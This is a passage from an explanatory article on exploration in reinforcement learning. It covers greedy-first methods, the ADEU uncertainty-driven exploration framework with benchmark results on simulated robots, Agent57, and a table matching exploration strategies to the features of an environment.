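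A later study of 524 public datasets reportedly found that greedy choice outperformed a wide range of rivals on more than 400 of them. Slivkins and colleagues describe the large-scale evidence as mixed. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) adds that this kind of accidental exploration may fail if the environment changes over time.

An agent does not have to know beforehand whether there is enough variety. Bastani and colleagues' *Greedy-First* algorithm acts greedily while testing whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and starts to explore only if they are not. In simulations, it outperformed standard exploring algorithms even when there was too little variety.

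### Exploring only where the policy is unsure

In a task with many steps, an agent also has to decide when in an episode to explore. A walking robot that has learned its first few steps should repeat them before experimenting, because an early mistake ends the episode. An epsilon-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 completes only about one in 2,400 attempts at a familiar 100-step path without straying. An exploration bonus may also pull an agent off the path, since everything beside it is unfamiliar.

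Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis (2026), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration*, presented a method called ADEU at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. In each state s, the agent draws its action from a distribution with

centre π(s) and spread g(f(s))

where π(s) is the action it has learned, f(s) is any measure of uncertainty, and g keeps the spread within limits. The agent stays close to its policy where it is confident and acts more randomly where it is not. Unlike a bonus, the uncertainty gives it no reason to travel to an unfamiliar place.

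ADEU suits tasks where each correct step leads to a better reward and the agent mainly has to extend a path. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis built such a task on a 1,500 × 1,500 grid of ice with a single safe path and holes that ended the episode. ADEU reached the goal reliably after about 4,500 episodes, and an optimistic ensemble did so after 16,800. Epsilon-greedy and a count-based bonus both failed within 30,000 episodes. If the familiar path is mediocre, the agent's confidence keeps it there, so ADEU also runs some episodes with the same amount of randomness everywhere.

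They then tested ADEU on simulated robots, using a learning algorithm called TD3. The table gives the average reward during training over 15 runs. "Constant" is ADEU with an uninformative f(s), which makes it equivalent to plain TD3.

| Robot task | Constant | ADEU, RND error | ADEU, ensemble | RND bonus | Optimistic ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 564 | 745 | 413 | 1 | 355 |
| Hopper | 376 | 733 | 293 | 10 | 245 |
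| Swimmer | 40 | 52 | 36 | −3 | 32 |
| Ant | 345 | 1,072 | 1,134 | −2,658 | 585 |
| Humanoid | 86 | 313 | 512 | 85 | 89 |
| Humanoid Standup | 61,511 | 73,895 | 72,978 | 55,211 | 54,928 |

Using the RND error to control the randomness helped on every task, while giving the agent the same error as a bonus hurt on all of them. The choice of measure also mattered, since the ensemble version did worse than the constant on three tasks.

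Some of the improvement may have come from exploring less overall. ADEU's spread ranged from 0.1 to 0.2, while the constant version apparently used 0.2 throughout. A constant version with a lower setting would have been a fairer comparison.

ADEU also solved larger DeepSea grids than competing methods, up to about 80 rows, but only by imitating the method that repeats random actions, so this result is not evidence for exploring according to uncertainty.

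A safety version of ADEU divides the uncertainty by the expected harm, so the agent sticks to its policy where a mistake would be serious. On an ice grid with forbidden cells, this version had no violations and an average reward of 19,255. Without the safety term, ADEU averaged 0.01 violations per episode and a reward of 59,865. Both versions had already learned a safe policy near the forbidden cells. The other methods apparently had not, so the comparison with them is uneven.

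### Learning how much to explore

An agent can also learn how much to explore during training. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, learned 32 policies with different bonus sizes and discount factors, ranging from purely exploiting to strongly exploring. A UCB rule picked a policy for each episode based on the game reward each had recently earned. Like DEEP, Agent57 estimated the value of the task and the value of the bonus with separate networks.

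Agent57 was the first agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames of play. In 2022, its successor MEME did the same with about 200 times less experience. Agent57 uses a selector to choose among policies that explore to different degrees, based on the rewards they earn. Until one of them finds a reward, they all score the same, so the selector has no basis for choosing.

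Later methods, including EIPO and MaxInfoRL, adjust exploration more finely. Other methods use a trigger to switch between exploiting and exploring within an episode. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis treat these as a special case of their framework.

An agent can learn to check without any exploration setting. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents trained only to maximise reward learned to seek information in bandit problems and grid worlds, because the same task came up repeatedly and they could remember what they had found. When the researchers removed either the repetition or the memory, exploration collapsed.

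### Matching the strategy to the environment

A designer can often choose a strategy after a few quick tests. The first should be whether irreversible harm is possible, because an agent that finds out by trial and error may not get to try again. The other tests only roughly narrow the choice.

| Feature | Cheap test | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Search logs or a simulator for states with no way back | If there are any, restrict the agent to known safe actions nearby and let it ask for help |
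| Depth of reward | Run a few hundred episodes with random deviations from the current policy | If several do better, explore at random; if none does, use directed exploration that plans ahead |
| Dead ends | Start random play from the farthest places it has reached and see whether it gets out | If it rarely does, use optimism with a learned model |
| Time left | Compare the number of options with the square root of the remaining steps | If there are more options, try a random subset or settle for a good one; if fewer, use Thompson sampling or mild optimism |
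| Variety of situations | See whether a greedy agent still picks every option in some situations | If it does, stay greedy; if not, explore the neglected options |
| Reuse of knowledge | Move the start or the goal and rerun the learned policy | If it fails and such changes are likely, explore widely first; otherwise check only what the present task needs |
| Quality of the uncertainty estimate | Replace the estimate with a constant, and see whether the original fades at a source of pure noise | If it does no better than the constant or never fades, use another estimate or explore at random |
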